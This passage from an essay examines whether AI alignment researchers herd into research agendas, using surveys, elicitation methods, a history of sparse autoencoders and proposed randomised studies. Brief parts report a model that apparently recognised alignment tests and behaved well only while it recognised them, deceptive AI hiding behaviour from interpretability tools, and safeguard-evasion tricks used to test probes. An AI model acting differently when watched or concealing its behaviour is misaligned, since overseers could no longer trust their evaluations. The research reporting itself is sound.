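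To separate the two effects, a study could show some people only the ratings and others only the reasons. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports something like the reasons-only condition. The study surveyed 111 AI experts and tested whether their opinions shifted after an intervention midway through the questionnaire, but only 87 continued past that point. It did not check whether the shifts lasted.

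### Surveys and agreed priorities from 2026

No survey from 2026 appears to cover how alignment researchers in general rank research agendas, or how they expect their colleagues to rank them. The closest available evidence mostly records what people say after discussion, or covers other questions.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) began as a draft that went to a steering committee and all the conference participants, and it was revised over several rounds of feedback. This is a sensible way to produce a document that many people can support, but because everyone responded to the same draft, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) does contain scores, from a workshop with 14 participants, but the scores concern AI security and the participants refined the list of options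 together.

In 2026, the group Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) asked 14 researchers to respond privately to statements about alignment, then put the same statements publicly to readers of the EA Forum. One statement was that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools. On the forum, 84 percent agreed, but the researchers were divided, with an average response of 0.4 on a scale from −5 to 5.

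Different people answered in private and in public, so comparing their answers can't test whether researchers were hiding doubts about interpretability. The private answers were less sceptical than the public ones, the opposite of what would be expected if they were. The panel was also unusual. A commenter pointed out that about half of its members worked mainly on animal welfare, the possible sentience of AI systems or extreme suffering, and CaML accepted the criticism.

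When CaML launched a second set of polls, it said that people it had spoken to had very different ideas about where the alignment community stood. This disagreement resembles AE Studio's findings on timelines and capabilities more than its finding on agendas. Researchers may know which agendas are popular because they can see where people work, but still know little about the beliefs behind those choices.

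### Two ways to get candid answers

Surveys that ask researchers for their own views and their predictions of others' views depend on honest answers, and a researcher may hesitate to criticise her employer's agenda even on an anonymous form. Two techniques can help, but they reveal only what people currently believe, so they cannot recover an independent impression that someone has lost.

The Bayesian truth serum, devised by Dražen Prelec, rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Each respondent gives her own answer and estimates how many others will give each answer. The score for an answer is

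log(actual share / predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's estimates. Suppose that 30 percent of researchers say they doubt an agenda, but the predicted share is 15 percent. Those who expressed doubt each score log 2, or about 0.69, while those who expressed support score log(0.70/0.85), or about −0.19. A second score rewards accurate estimates.

This encourages honesty because a person's own opinion is evidence about how common that opinion is. Suppose everyone knows that either 20 or 40 percent of researchers are doubters and thinks the two equally likely. A doubter counts herself as evidence for the higher figure, so she expects about 33 percent to be doubters, while a supporter expects about 29 percent. The doubter therefore believes that others, on average, underestimate doubt. If everyone else answers honestly, each person should expect the following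 average scores.

| | Says she doubts the agenda | Says she supports it |
|---|---|---|
| **Real doubter** | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| **Real supporter** | −0.10 | 0.01 |

Both do best by telling the truth. The truth serum needs a fairly large group whose members start from similar assumptions and trust the scoring. A small prize may not outweigh the fear of losing a job. AE Studio collected researchers' own views and their predictions of others' views but didn't score them this way. It suggested that a future tool could have people predict the full spread of answers, which the truth serum requires.

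A list experiment lets people answer a sensitive question without revealing their individual answers. The organiser randomly divides researchers into two groups. One group sees three harmless statements, such as "I have changed jobs in the past two years", and each person reports only how many are true. The other group sees the same three plus "I doubt that my agenda will make AI safer". If the groups report averages of 1.40 and 1.65, about 25 percent of researchers have doubts, though nobody can tell which ones. If only 10 percent of similar researchers admit to doubts when asked directly, the 15-point difference estimates the share who hide them.

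The organiser should choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person, because someone for whom all four statements are true has to report "four", which reveals her doubt.

This privacy makes the estimate much less precise, because the harmless statements add random variation. If the counts have a standard deviation of about 0.9, a sample of 120 researchers gives a margin of error of roughly 32 percentage points. Even if all roughly 600 technical researchers in McAleese's count took part, the margin would be about 14 points. A list experiment could therefore show that half the field had doubts, but it couldn't reliably distinguish 10 percent from none.

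## The rise and retreat of sparse autoencoders as a test case

The history of a research agenda can show how researchers behaved as the evidence changed, whereas a survey records what they believed at one moment. Sparse autoencoders, an interpretability method, have an unusually well-documented history. Many researchers took up the method in 2024, and in March 2025 one of the leading teams announced that it was moving on and explained why.

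### What a sparse autoencoder does

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers first hoped to understand these one neuron at a time, but many neurons seemed to have no single meaning. In the most famous example, a neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire recalls this neuron in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026).

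The leading explanation was superposition. On this view, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a direction, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons. One neuron then belongs to many patterns and looks incoherent by itself. If only a few concepts are present at a time, an activation *x* is roughly a sum

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where each *d* is a concept's direction, each *z* is how strongly that concept is present, and nearly all the *z* values are zero.

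A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns the directions from examples. One half turns an activation into *z* values, and the other half uses them to build a copy of the activation, x̂. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ).

The first term grows as the copy gets worse, the second grows as the autoencoder uses more concepts at once, and λ sets the balance between them. In one setup from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), each activation has 2,304 numbers, and the autoencoder describes it with about 160 directions from a dictionary of 73,728. Researchers then label a direction by reading the text that activates it.

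Researchers don't have to specify which concepts the autoencoder should look for. If it worked perfectly, they could list everything a model represents, including things they had not thought to check, such as an intention to deceive. Sam Marks, who has built interpretability methods on sparse autoencoders, thinks this hope of a complete and accurate account excited many of his colleagues, perhaps most.

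Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to compare with the dictionary. An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well from few directions even if those directions don't match the model's concepts.

### Two papers and a crowded year

In December 2022, an interim report on LessWrong proposed using sparse autoencoders to undo superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic published in early October 2023, made the method famous. A separate team led by Hoagy Cunningham had released a similar paper in September. Both teams worked with small language models and found directions that people could label, such as ones for DNA sequences and legal terms.

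Researchers scaled the method up in 2024. Anthropic applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet and briefly released "Golden Gate Claude", a version that talked constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge because staff had amplified one direction in its activations. OpenAI trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released a large free collection for its Gemma models. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists seven new designs from 2024, six of them dated between 26 April and 31 July.

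In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, interpretability researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso credits much of the method's popularity to the charisma of Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, and to the number of keen young people Nanda was mentoring. Free software added to the method's appeal by making it easier to use, whatever its merits. By early 2025, a newcomer could download trained autoencoders and look up their directions on Neuronpedia, a public website.

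### The results that went against it

In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, building probes. Probes are simple classifiers that use a model's activations to predict, for example, whether a news headline came from a front page. Ordinary probes use the raw activations, while sparse autoencoder probes use a few of the learned directions, which ought to help when training examples are scarce, mislabelled or unlike the test examples.

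Across 113 datasets, the autoencoder probes beat the ordinary methods only 2.2 percent of the time. When they used every word of a passage instead of just the last, they won 19.6 percent of the time, but this fell to 8.7 percent once the ordinary probes also used every word. In one failure, a direction that detected the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 when the sentences were in French (guessing scores 0.5).

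In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar test. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, then tested them on new datasets containing tricks for evading a model's safeguards that were absent from the training data. Ordinary probes were nearly perfect. A probe using a single autoencoder direction failed to fit even its training examples, and one using about twenty did well on the original data but worse on the new datasets. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap with ordinary probes. The team said it would deprioritise basic research on the method and speculated that the field was "over-invested" in it.

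DeepMind's team went further in December 2025, when it gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it called for work that researchers can check against concrete tasks. It admitted "significant tactical errors" in its 2024 work on sparse autoencoders, and felt it had learned little about how promising they were in the first six months after Anthropic's paper. It had been trying to make autoencoders reproduce activations more accurately without knowing how accurate they needed to be.

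Its example of a better approach came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour in a set of alignment tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed that recognition with a direction made from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 percent. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this much simpler tool.

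In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual scores for sparse autoencoders were meaningful. They first created synthetic data with 3,200 known concepts. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the concepts, though they accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent, and it recovered nearly all of the concepts in an easier version where every concept was equally common.

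They then trained autoencoders on real language models with some parts fixed at, or held close to, random values.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the copied activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How interpretable the directions look | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few directions | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One version of this test is weaker than it sounds. It kept each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Such a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a true concept, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so this version leaves a lot of room for learning. The versions that fix the directions or the activation patterns completely do not have this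 problem.

### A return to neurons

Other researchers began to question whether the field had needed sparse autoencoders in the first place. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's own neurons described its computations as sparsely as the directions learned by sparse autoencoders did.

In October, Cammarata went further, reporting a preliminary audit of one open model in which roughly 90 percent of neurons had one main function and about 7 percent had two related ones, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, found that switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations among one model's specialised neurons raised its prediction error by only 2.9 percent.

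Two Anthropic researchers, one of them on its fellowship programme, reached a similar conclusion in November by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled.

Five days later, a group writing as inneratom-ai checked the sparsity result on 23 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. For each word or word fragment, larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Even if each neuron had one clear job, an explanation of a single prediction could still be far too long to read.

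### Two teams with the same starting point

Two teams published the same method within weeks of each other in 2023. Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that a method was a natural next step only if the teams had no common source, but these teams shared at least two sources.

Anthropic researchers had set out the superposition hypothesis in detail in 2022, and Tigges and colleagues trace both 2023 papers to that line of work. The interim report of December 2022 publicly proposed the method about nine months before either paper appeared. Lee Sharkey co-wrote both the report and Cunningham's paper, so one of the teams was partly continuing its own work. By 2024 the teams had begun to merge, and Cunningham co-wrote Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet.

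The two teams' choice of the same method is therefore little more evidence than one team's choice would be. Their experiments are stronger evidence, because each team trained its own autoencoders and found directions that people could interpret. That made it fairly certain by late 2023 that the method produced such directions, though neither experiment could establish that the model used them in its computations.

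A shared premise could also have misled both teams. Cammarata and Chris Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic, found the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In that circuit, an image model seemed to spread a car concept across unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks they misread it and knows of no other published circuit of the kind needed to show superposition.

But researchers had other reasons to give up on neurons. In 2023 a rater at Anthropic could form no hypothesis about the median neuron in a small language model. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two companies had studied different models and reached the same discouraging conclusion. If Cammarata is right that better tools and newer models account for much of the change since then, researchers who moved to sparse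 autoencoders in 2023 were following the evidence they had, even if that evidence was misleading.

### Why early failures were rare

Kantamneni and colleagues were surprised by how few negative results they could find. They knew of two on practical tasks. The earlier one appeared in September 2024, eleven months after Anthropic's paper. If the method had been working, there should have been many successes on such tasks, but they cited only about five. Three of these were case studies of a single example, and their comparisons varied in rigour.

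Few successes or failures were published, probably because hardly anyone had run the test. Researchers mostly measured how accurately autoencoders reproduced activations, and improving that accuracy was enough for a paper. Some failures may also have gone unpublished, but DeepMind's account of its year's work suggests that even a well-funded team had spent months without looking for failures.

The tests that researchers did run were very unlikely to produce unfavorable results. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026), Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose internal values were random. In many settings, the directions the autoencoders found scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained models.

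Someone who trained her first autoencoder in 2024, saw hundreds of readable directions and decided to work on the method was using her own evidence. Thousands of people could have done the same without copying one another, much as researchers once studied saliency maps carefully and still believed in them. But if readable directions would have appeared whether or not the method had found the model's real concepts, seeing them gave her almost no evidence that it had.

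Outside researchers scrutinized the claims about neurons much sooner. *LLMs are not already clean* appeared 18 days after Goodfire's technical paper. It tests only how many neurons a model needs, and the group's check of the 90 percent figure is still to come. Some researchers may have learned from the earlier episode to test a popular claim before building on it.

### How much one announcement should have counted

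Garriga-Alonso thinks opinion turned with DeepMind's post of March 2025. In the post, Smith and colleagues wrote that their probing results were disheartening but not enough to justify changing direction. They also relied on three studies by others, in which sparse autoencoders did poorly at probing, steering models and making models forget dangerous knowledge.

Those studies overlap in authorship and tools. Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote both the DeepMind post and the February probing study, and Arthur Conmy co-wrote both the post and the study of forgetting. The four works would still score as about 95 percent independent on Danchev and colleagues' measure of shared authorship, described earlier for drug research, because most of the other authors differ. The measure does not account for Nanda's role as senior author of the February study and head of the DeepMind team. Both probing studies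 also used DeepMind's collection of autoencoders, although Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main results with another collection on a Llama model.

A reader could easily have counted the same results twice. In a simplified example, the four pieces of work are independent, and each is twice as likely to come out badly if sparse autoencoders are a disappointment as if they are not. Four bad results together then multiply the odds of disappointment by 16. Someone who had already read the other three, and so multiplied her odds by 8, should only double them again on reading DeepMind's post. If she instead treats the team's decision as a fresh expert judgement worth the full factor of 16, she multiplies her odds by 128 in total.

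Specialists disagreed about what the probing test showed. In a public exchange after the post, Marks argued that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not produce better probes. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on a few human concepts, so a failure should lower hopes for interpretability in general more than for sparse autoencoders in particular. Later work on neurons gives his view some support. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons, too, usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

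Nanda replied that he changed his mind because the autoencoders had failed at several tasks and had known defects, and because most of their successes seemed contrived. He also acknowledged that the team's own experiment was more emotionally striking than the other evidence, and that his colleagues disagreed about how much weight it deserved. People who are weighing evidence tend to talk this way, so the DeepMind team is a poor example of researchers herding away from a method. The researchers who followed them are harder to judge because few have explained their reasons publicly.

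### Papers after the retreat

If researchers had taken up sparse autoencoders in a simple cascade, moderately bad news should have stopped newcomers from joining. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, provides the closest thing to a yearly count.

| Main topic | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 12 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
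| Designing the autoencoders | 1 | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Interpreting and testing their directions | 0 | 4 | 13 | 16 |
| Circuits and reasoning | 0 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Safety and alignment | 0 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Language, text analysis and retrieval | 0 | 2 | 15 | 11 |
| Speech, images and other media | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| **Total** | **1** | **18** | **53** | **66** |

Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that the table doesn't show how fast the literature grew. They chose the studies for a survey of language research, searched mainly for work from 2024 onwards, and dated each study by its latest version, so a project that began before DeepMind's announcement could easily appear under 2026. Judging by the table, though, a collapse in published work is unlikely.

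The mix of topics is more revealing. Designing new autoencoders fell from 28 percent of the studies in 2024 to 15 percent in 2026. Smith and colleagues had wanted less of this work and had asked for more research on the method's limitations. The arguments may have persuaded researchers, or researchers may have stopped inventing new designs because good enough ones already existed, as happens with most tools.

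Most of the increase in papers from 2025 to 2026 came from work on speech, images and other media. Someone who uses a sparse autoencoder to study speech recognition isn't relying on it to catch a deceptive AI, and need not care whether DeepMind still expects it to. The software is free, and the method sometimes reveals things that nobody thought to look for. These papers are therefore weak evidence that herding continued.

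More than a year after the announcement, specialists who had seen much the same evidence were still working in different directions. Garriga-Alonso reports that Sharkey's group gave up on sparse autoencoders because of its views on the nature of a network's concepts, and began breaking down the network's weights instead. Sharkey had helped to start the agenda and reached his conclusion on different grounds from the probing studies, so his departure adds more independent evidence than another failed probe would. But in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026, researchers were still developing new sparse autoencoders and calling them valuable.

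### A bubble or a reasonable bet

The case for a bubble rests mainly on events in 2024. Researchers produced many designs to improve a score that nobody could connect to safety, while Nanda, a charismatic mentor, and Anthropic, a famous company, drew in newcomers. DeepMind's team now says that interpretability researchers, itself included, have a strong bias towards exciting and intellectually satisfying techniques. That shared bias would draw many researchers to the same agenda even if nobody copied anyone, which would not be herding. Joining out of admiration for Nanda or Anthropic would be closer to herding, but some newcomers presumably also read the papers and found them convincing.

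The other reading is that sparse autoencoders were a long shot worth taking. Smith and colleagues thought the field's large investment made most sense while the method might transform the rest of interpretability. Suppose success would be worth 20 times as much as an ordinary project, and failure nothing. A researcher who gives the method a 10 percent chance of success should join, because the bet is worth two ordinary projects. She should leave once the chance drops below 5 percent. Evidence just over twice as likely under failure as under success would lower her estimate from 10 percent to that threshold.

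Even if everyone in this example decides alone, they will still arrive together, then leave together after fairly modest bad news. A sudden retreat is therefore weaker evidence of a cascade than the basic theory suggests when people were first attracted by a small chance of a very large payoff. The timing also fits a bet that people were willing to revise, with about 18 months between Anthropic's paper and DeepMind's announcement. So does the fact that some of the method's main promoters ran the tests that counted against it.

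Both readings can be partly right. It may have been sensible for the first twenty people to work on sparse autoencoders, because their work would show whether the method was useful. It was less sensible for the next hundred to join before anyone had checked, and DeepMind mostly regrets how long that check took.

### Leaving as a herd

Garriga-Alonso thinks the retreat has gone too far. People now tell him that sparse autoencoders don't work and imply that he should study something else. He concedes that the method never helped his own research, that autoencoders reproduce only about 80 percent of the variation in a model's activations, and that many of the directions make no sense. Many others do, though, and he considers the method the best attempt so far to find the concepts a language model uses. He believes that finding those concepts is the only way to fully understand the model. He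 also interprets the results on random networks differently, as a sign that automated labelling is still poor.

Several of his suggested improvements are untested, such as letting the autoencoder use earlier words when choosing directions. A method with known faults and untried fixes may deserve more researchers than it has now that it is out of fashion, although the same could be said of almost any abandoned method.

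If researchers dropped sparse autoencoders because DeepMind did, and would have stayed on their own evidence, they herded out of the agenda just as others may have herded into it. How they describe the method can help show whether this happened. Smith and colleagues wrote that they did not think it useless, that others should still work on it, and that it remained promising for investigating strange behaviour in models. DeepMind repeated in December that it was a powerful tool for discovering the unexpected. Someone who has read this and says flatly that "SAEs don't work" is claiming more than DeepMind did. She may have her own evidence, but she may also have picked up the conclusion without the reasons, like the papers that cited Greenberg's muscle studies for findings they did not contain.

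The same question now arises about neurons. Cammarata's essay spread widely in October 2026, and a researcher who switches to neurons this winter could be responding to new measurements or to the essay's popularity. Arora and colleagues had published similar evidence nine months earlier, so anyone who ignored it then and is convinced now should be able to say what the later work added.

### What the history leaves open

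Nobody recorded what researchers thought of sparse autoencoders before they learned who else was using them. Without that record, the history can make herding more or less plausible at each stage but can't show what share of researchers herded. Sparse autoencoders are also only one case, which attracts attention because a leading team turned against them so publicly. Agendas that attracted researchers just as fast and then held up have no comparable post-mortem, so this case can't show how often a popular alignment agenda turns out to be a mistake.

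The verdict on the method is unsettled too. Sparse autoencoders may yet improve, and probing may have been the wrong test for them.

Few researchers publish a decision not to start a line of work, so accounts of sparse autoencoders omit the researchers who looked at the method in 2024, found it unconvincing and chose to work on something else.

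## Why the distinction is hard to draw in alignment, and designs that could help

Researchers could compare sparse autoencoders with ordinary probes because each probe's answers were either right or wrong. Nobody can score a whole alignment agenda that way, which is one reason herding is harder to detect in alignment than among investors or diners. Five further obstacles come from how alignment researchers produce evidence, learn about new models and find work.

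### No outcome to score

An alignment agenda succeeds if it prevents harm from AI systems that mostly don't exist yet. Until those systems exist, an observer can't tell which researchers chose well, whether their private signals were accurate, or how much their errors overlapped.

Researchers can instead predict results that will arrive sooner. The economists DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt proposed this for social science in *Predict science to improve science* (2019), and a platform for collecting such predictions followed. In *Forecasting Social Science* (2025), DellaVigna and Vivalt analysed 53,298 forecasts about 100 projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast was quite accurate, though forecasters tended to overestimate effects. Experts in a field were no more accurate than other forecasters, and the more confident forecasters were less accurate. If alignment is similar, a newcomer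 would do better to follow the average forecast than the most confident specialist.

A useful prediction needs a named result and a date. Amodei's essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in AI models by 2027 (Gülen, 2025, *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*). Neel Nanda is more pessimistic in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, and notes that he used to hold the position he criticises. Both men could claim to be right in a year's time, because nobody has defined "reliably" or "most", or said whether "by 2027" means the start or end of the year. A clearer prediction would be that, in a blind test on 20 models, ten of them with planted faults, auditors with interpretability tools will find at least three more faults than auditors without them. Researchers would record their probabilities before the test.

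With enough of these predictions, an observer could estimate the effective number of independent opinions in a group by dividing the average squared error of individual forecasts by the average squared error of the group's mean forecast. If individuals typically miss by 10 percentage points and the group's mean by 5, the estimate is 100/25, or four, however many people took part. A surprising result makes everyone wrong in the same direction, which lowers the figure, so it is most useful for comparing two groups on the same questions, such as researchers inside and outside an agenda.

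Research results are hard to predict even when they arrive quickly. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 researchers which of two AI research ideas had done better on standard tests. The 45 pairs came from five areas, including alignment. The majority vote of five specialists was right 48.9 percent of the time, no better than a coin toss, although with 45 pairs the margin of error is about 15 points. Individual specialists sided with their group's majority 75.1 percent of the time. This is weak evidence of shared judgement, because five people tossing coins would side with their majority 69 percent of the time.

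If researchers' private signals about whole agendas are nearly this weak, wrong cascades are much more likely. In the earlier worked example, signals that were right 70 percent of the time led to a wrong cascade in about 25 percent of cases. That rises to 43 percent when signals are right 55 percent of the time.

AI systems may be better at this than people. After Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on past results and gave it a tool for finding papers, it chose correctly for 64.4 percent of the same pairs. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports 77.1 percent accuracy for a small model on a different set of pairs. Such a system could provide a baseline for how well results can be predicted from the published literature. Interpretability researchers who predict their own agenda's results better than the baseline probably have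 useful private signals.

A good forecaster can be working on the wrong agenda. *What just happened?*, an essay by a former researcher at OpenAI and DeepMind, describes how the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made successful predictions about AI while working at OpenAI. People took his success as evidence for the company's research directions, although others there had very different reasons for pursuing them. Predictions should therefore be about results that test an agenda's account of how it would make AI safer.

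### Popular agendas produce more evidence

Suppose two agendas are equally good, and each project has a 10 percent chance of a striking result. An agenda with 200 projects will produce about 20 such results. An agenda with 10 projects will produce about one, and has a 35 percent chance of producing none. A newcomer who reads the literature without allowing for the number of attempts will find the larger agenda far more convincing.

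An agenda can fill up by luck, even if nobody pays attention to where other people work. Suppose two agendas each start with one published result. Each newcomer picks an agenda with a probability equal to its share of the results so far, then adds one result to it. In the long run, the first agenda's share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, so there is a 40 percent chance that one of the two ends up with more than 80 percent of the researchers. As in Music Lab, reruns could produce different winners, but here the newcomers would be following results instead of people, so a crowd that depends on early accidents is not necessarily a cascade.

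In one proposal, a funder would pay for projects on a popular agenda and an unpopular one, matched for money, time and researchers' seniority. Researchers willing to work on either would draw lots to decide which they joined. Outside judges would score every project, including the failures, on criteria set in advance.

If the trial counted only striking results, the funder would need about 200 projects on each agenda to reliably tell a 10 percent success rate from a 20 percent one. That is too many for a field in which McAleese counted only about 600 technical researchers. Scoring every project on a scale should require fewer projects. The trial would also measure only what another project on each agenda is worth today. Interpretability projects would benefit from mature software, but researchers have already made many of the easy discoveries.

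### New models move many researchers at once

The release of a much more capable model affects many researchers at once, so it is hard to tell whether those who then change direction are responding to the model or copying one another.

Herding is even harder to tell from justified convergence when only some researchers have seen the model. *What just happened?* quotes the writer Sebastian Mallaby on Geoffrey Irving's move from OpenAI to DeepMind. Irving knew that OpenAI had unreleased language models more than ten times larger than GPT-2, but he could not tell his new colleagues. He urged them to take language models more seriously, and in 2020 he and a colleague began work on DeepMind's first large language model. Colleagues who found his arguments incomplete could only guess from his urgency that he knew more than he could say. Irving was responding to evidence, but to an outsider DeepMind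 would have seemed to be following OpenAI.

Alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all built larger language models and then trained them on human feedback, which the essay also cites as evidence that their safety arguments were insincere. But the companies did not choose this approach independently, because some of the same people worked at more than one of them. Irving went from OpenAI to DeepMind, Jan Leike went from DeepMind to OpenAI, and Amodei left OpenAI and now runs Anthropic.

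Companies could make the causes easier to separate by using a lottery to decide which outside teams get early access to a new model. Half the teams would get it in January and the other half in April. Suppose that by March a topic's share of work has risen from 10 to 30 percent in the first group and from 10 to 18 percent in the second. The second group hasn't used the model, so its eight-point rise must have another cause. Copying could explain at most those eight points, since the first group's published results and other news would also have persuaded some people.

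Without a lottery, an observer could still compare company staff with outsiders. But the two groups differ in pay, training and aims as well as access, and staff who change jobs take their knowledge with them.

### Tools, mentors and jobs reward joining

Good software, mentors and jobs can draw researchers to an agenda whatever they think of its merits. *What just happened?* admits that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why its writer joined OpenAI. Few people are so frank, and many may not know how much such incentives influenced them.

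A choice experiment, a method from market research, may work better than asking researchers what they would choose if tools, mentors and jobs were equal, because that situation is hard to imagine. Each researcher would see pairs of job offers that varied at random in agenda, salary, mentor, computing power and the number of people already working on the agenda.

Suppose researchers choose agenda A 50 percent of the time when both agendas have 100 people, and 58 percent of the time when A has 300 people and the other has 30, with everything else about the offers equal. Popularity alone moved their choices by eight percentage points, which is a direct estimate of herding.

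Some respondents would suspect that the popular agenda had better tools, regardless of the offer's terms. Others might answer carelessly because turning down a hypothetical job has no consequences. A funder could discourage careless answers by announcing that it would make a few of the offers real and honour those respondents' choices.

### Published lists of research directions

Funders and companies often publish lists of research they would like to see. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) is a useful example because it comes with few formal incentives. Anthropic offers no research support for the directions and lacks the capacity to pursue many of them itself. To compile the list, which it calls a "tasting menu", Anthropic asked members of its Alignment Science team to describe problems or directions they thought important, then sorted the answers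 into categories such as AI control, scalable oversight and adversarial robustness.

Anthropic's list of research directions is informative because the team behind it works closely with advanced models. But Anthropic introduces the list as an answer to people who ask what research AI developers would find useful, so a student who hopes to work there could reasonably treat it as career advice. If a hundred readers take up the same direction, an observer can't tell which of them did so for career reasons, but all of them would have started from the same document. The list also doesn't show how many team members backed each direction, so some may rest on one person's opinion.

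This list is weak evidence for Hendrycks and Hiscott's charge that Anthropic's leaders are to blame for interpretability's popularity. On mechanistic interpretability, Anthropic only refers readers to another team's blog, and it encourages other ways of understanding what models are thinking. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, gave researchers a much stronger incentive in 2026. According to the directory *Funding* (2026), it offered between $300,000 and $1 million for new interpretability methods to detect and reduce deception by language models.

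An organisation could measure the effect of its list of research directions by choosing part of the list at random. Its staff might draw up 40 directions that they rated about equally, publish a random 20, and count the papers on all 40 two years later. The difference in paper counts between the two halves would combine the effects of information, incentives and being noticed. If the organisation also attached grants to a random ten of the published directions, it could measure how much the money added. The drawback is that 20 good ideas would be withheld from researchers for two years.

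The organisation could also show some researchers the list with its name on it and others the same list without the name. Wen and colleagues ran a similar test on their AI system by adding the names of famous laboratories, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, to the descriptions of losing ideas. The names did not mislead the system. Giving human researchers the same test would show how much a famous name sways them.

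### Independent checks are rare

As with the fifty readers of one paper, even careful readers depend on the original team if nobody else has repeated its experiment.

Navaie's 2026 pilot study suggests that this is common. None of its ten papers cited an independent check of its central claim. Four of the papers were about training models on human feedback, three about red-teaming and safety evaluation, two about mechanistic interpretability and one about robustness. With so few papers, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0 to 27.8 percent, so more than a quarter of alignment papers could cite such a check. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and two coders, is under way. If it also finds none among 30 papers, the upper limit will fall to about 11 percent.

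The measure probably undercounts checks. Other teams usually test a result after it is published, so a paper can rarely cite its own replication. Searching later papers for attempts to repeat each experiment would be fairer. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their limitations substantively, so alignment researchers seem more willing to admit doubts than to have others investigate them.

Navaie proposes that every major safety claim should face at least one hostile replication, in which an independent team tries to break the result. Bounties, contests and prediction markets could encourage more people to look for flaws. These measures would add independent evidence, whatever caused the crowding.

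Replications could also help reveal the cause. A funder might draw lots to decide which of an agenda's main claims to replicate first, and publish the results on dates fixed in advance. Newcomers who respond to evidence should become less interested soon after a replication fails. If newcomers' interest drops only when a leading team announces it is moving on, they are probably following the team.

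### Recording fellows' views before they meet mentors

The fellowship survey suggested earlier would be more informative if it included random assignment. The fuller version below draws on Da and Huang's experiment with hidden earnings forecasts and would also track which agenda people later joined.

1. After admission, but before meeting any mentors, each fellow privately scores six agendas from 0 to 10 for how much one more researcher would reduce the danger from AI. Applicants who had not yet been admitted might give the answers they thought the selectors wanted.
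2. The programme shows half the fellows, chosen at random, the scores of five other fellows, drawn by lot and without names. The other half spend the same time reading neutral descriptions of the agendas.
3. Everyone scores the agendas again on the same day, before they can compare notes.
4. Each fellow names several acceptable mentors from at least two agendas, and a lottery assigns one of them.
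5. Six months later, fellows score the agendas a third time and predict some named results from each. The programme records which agenda they are working on then and again two years later.

The random draw in the second step avoids the reflection problem. A fellow sees five enthusiasts or five sceptics by chance, so her background can't explain why her second score resembles theirs. If fellows who see an average score of 8 for interpretability end up 0.6 points higher than similar fellows who see an average of 6, then each extra point in the average they saw raised their own score by 0.3 points. If some fellows also change which agenda they rank first, the influence was strong enough to alter a choice.

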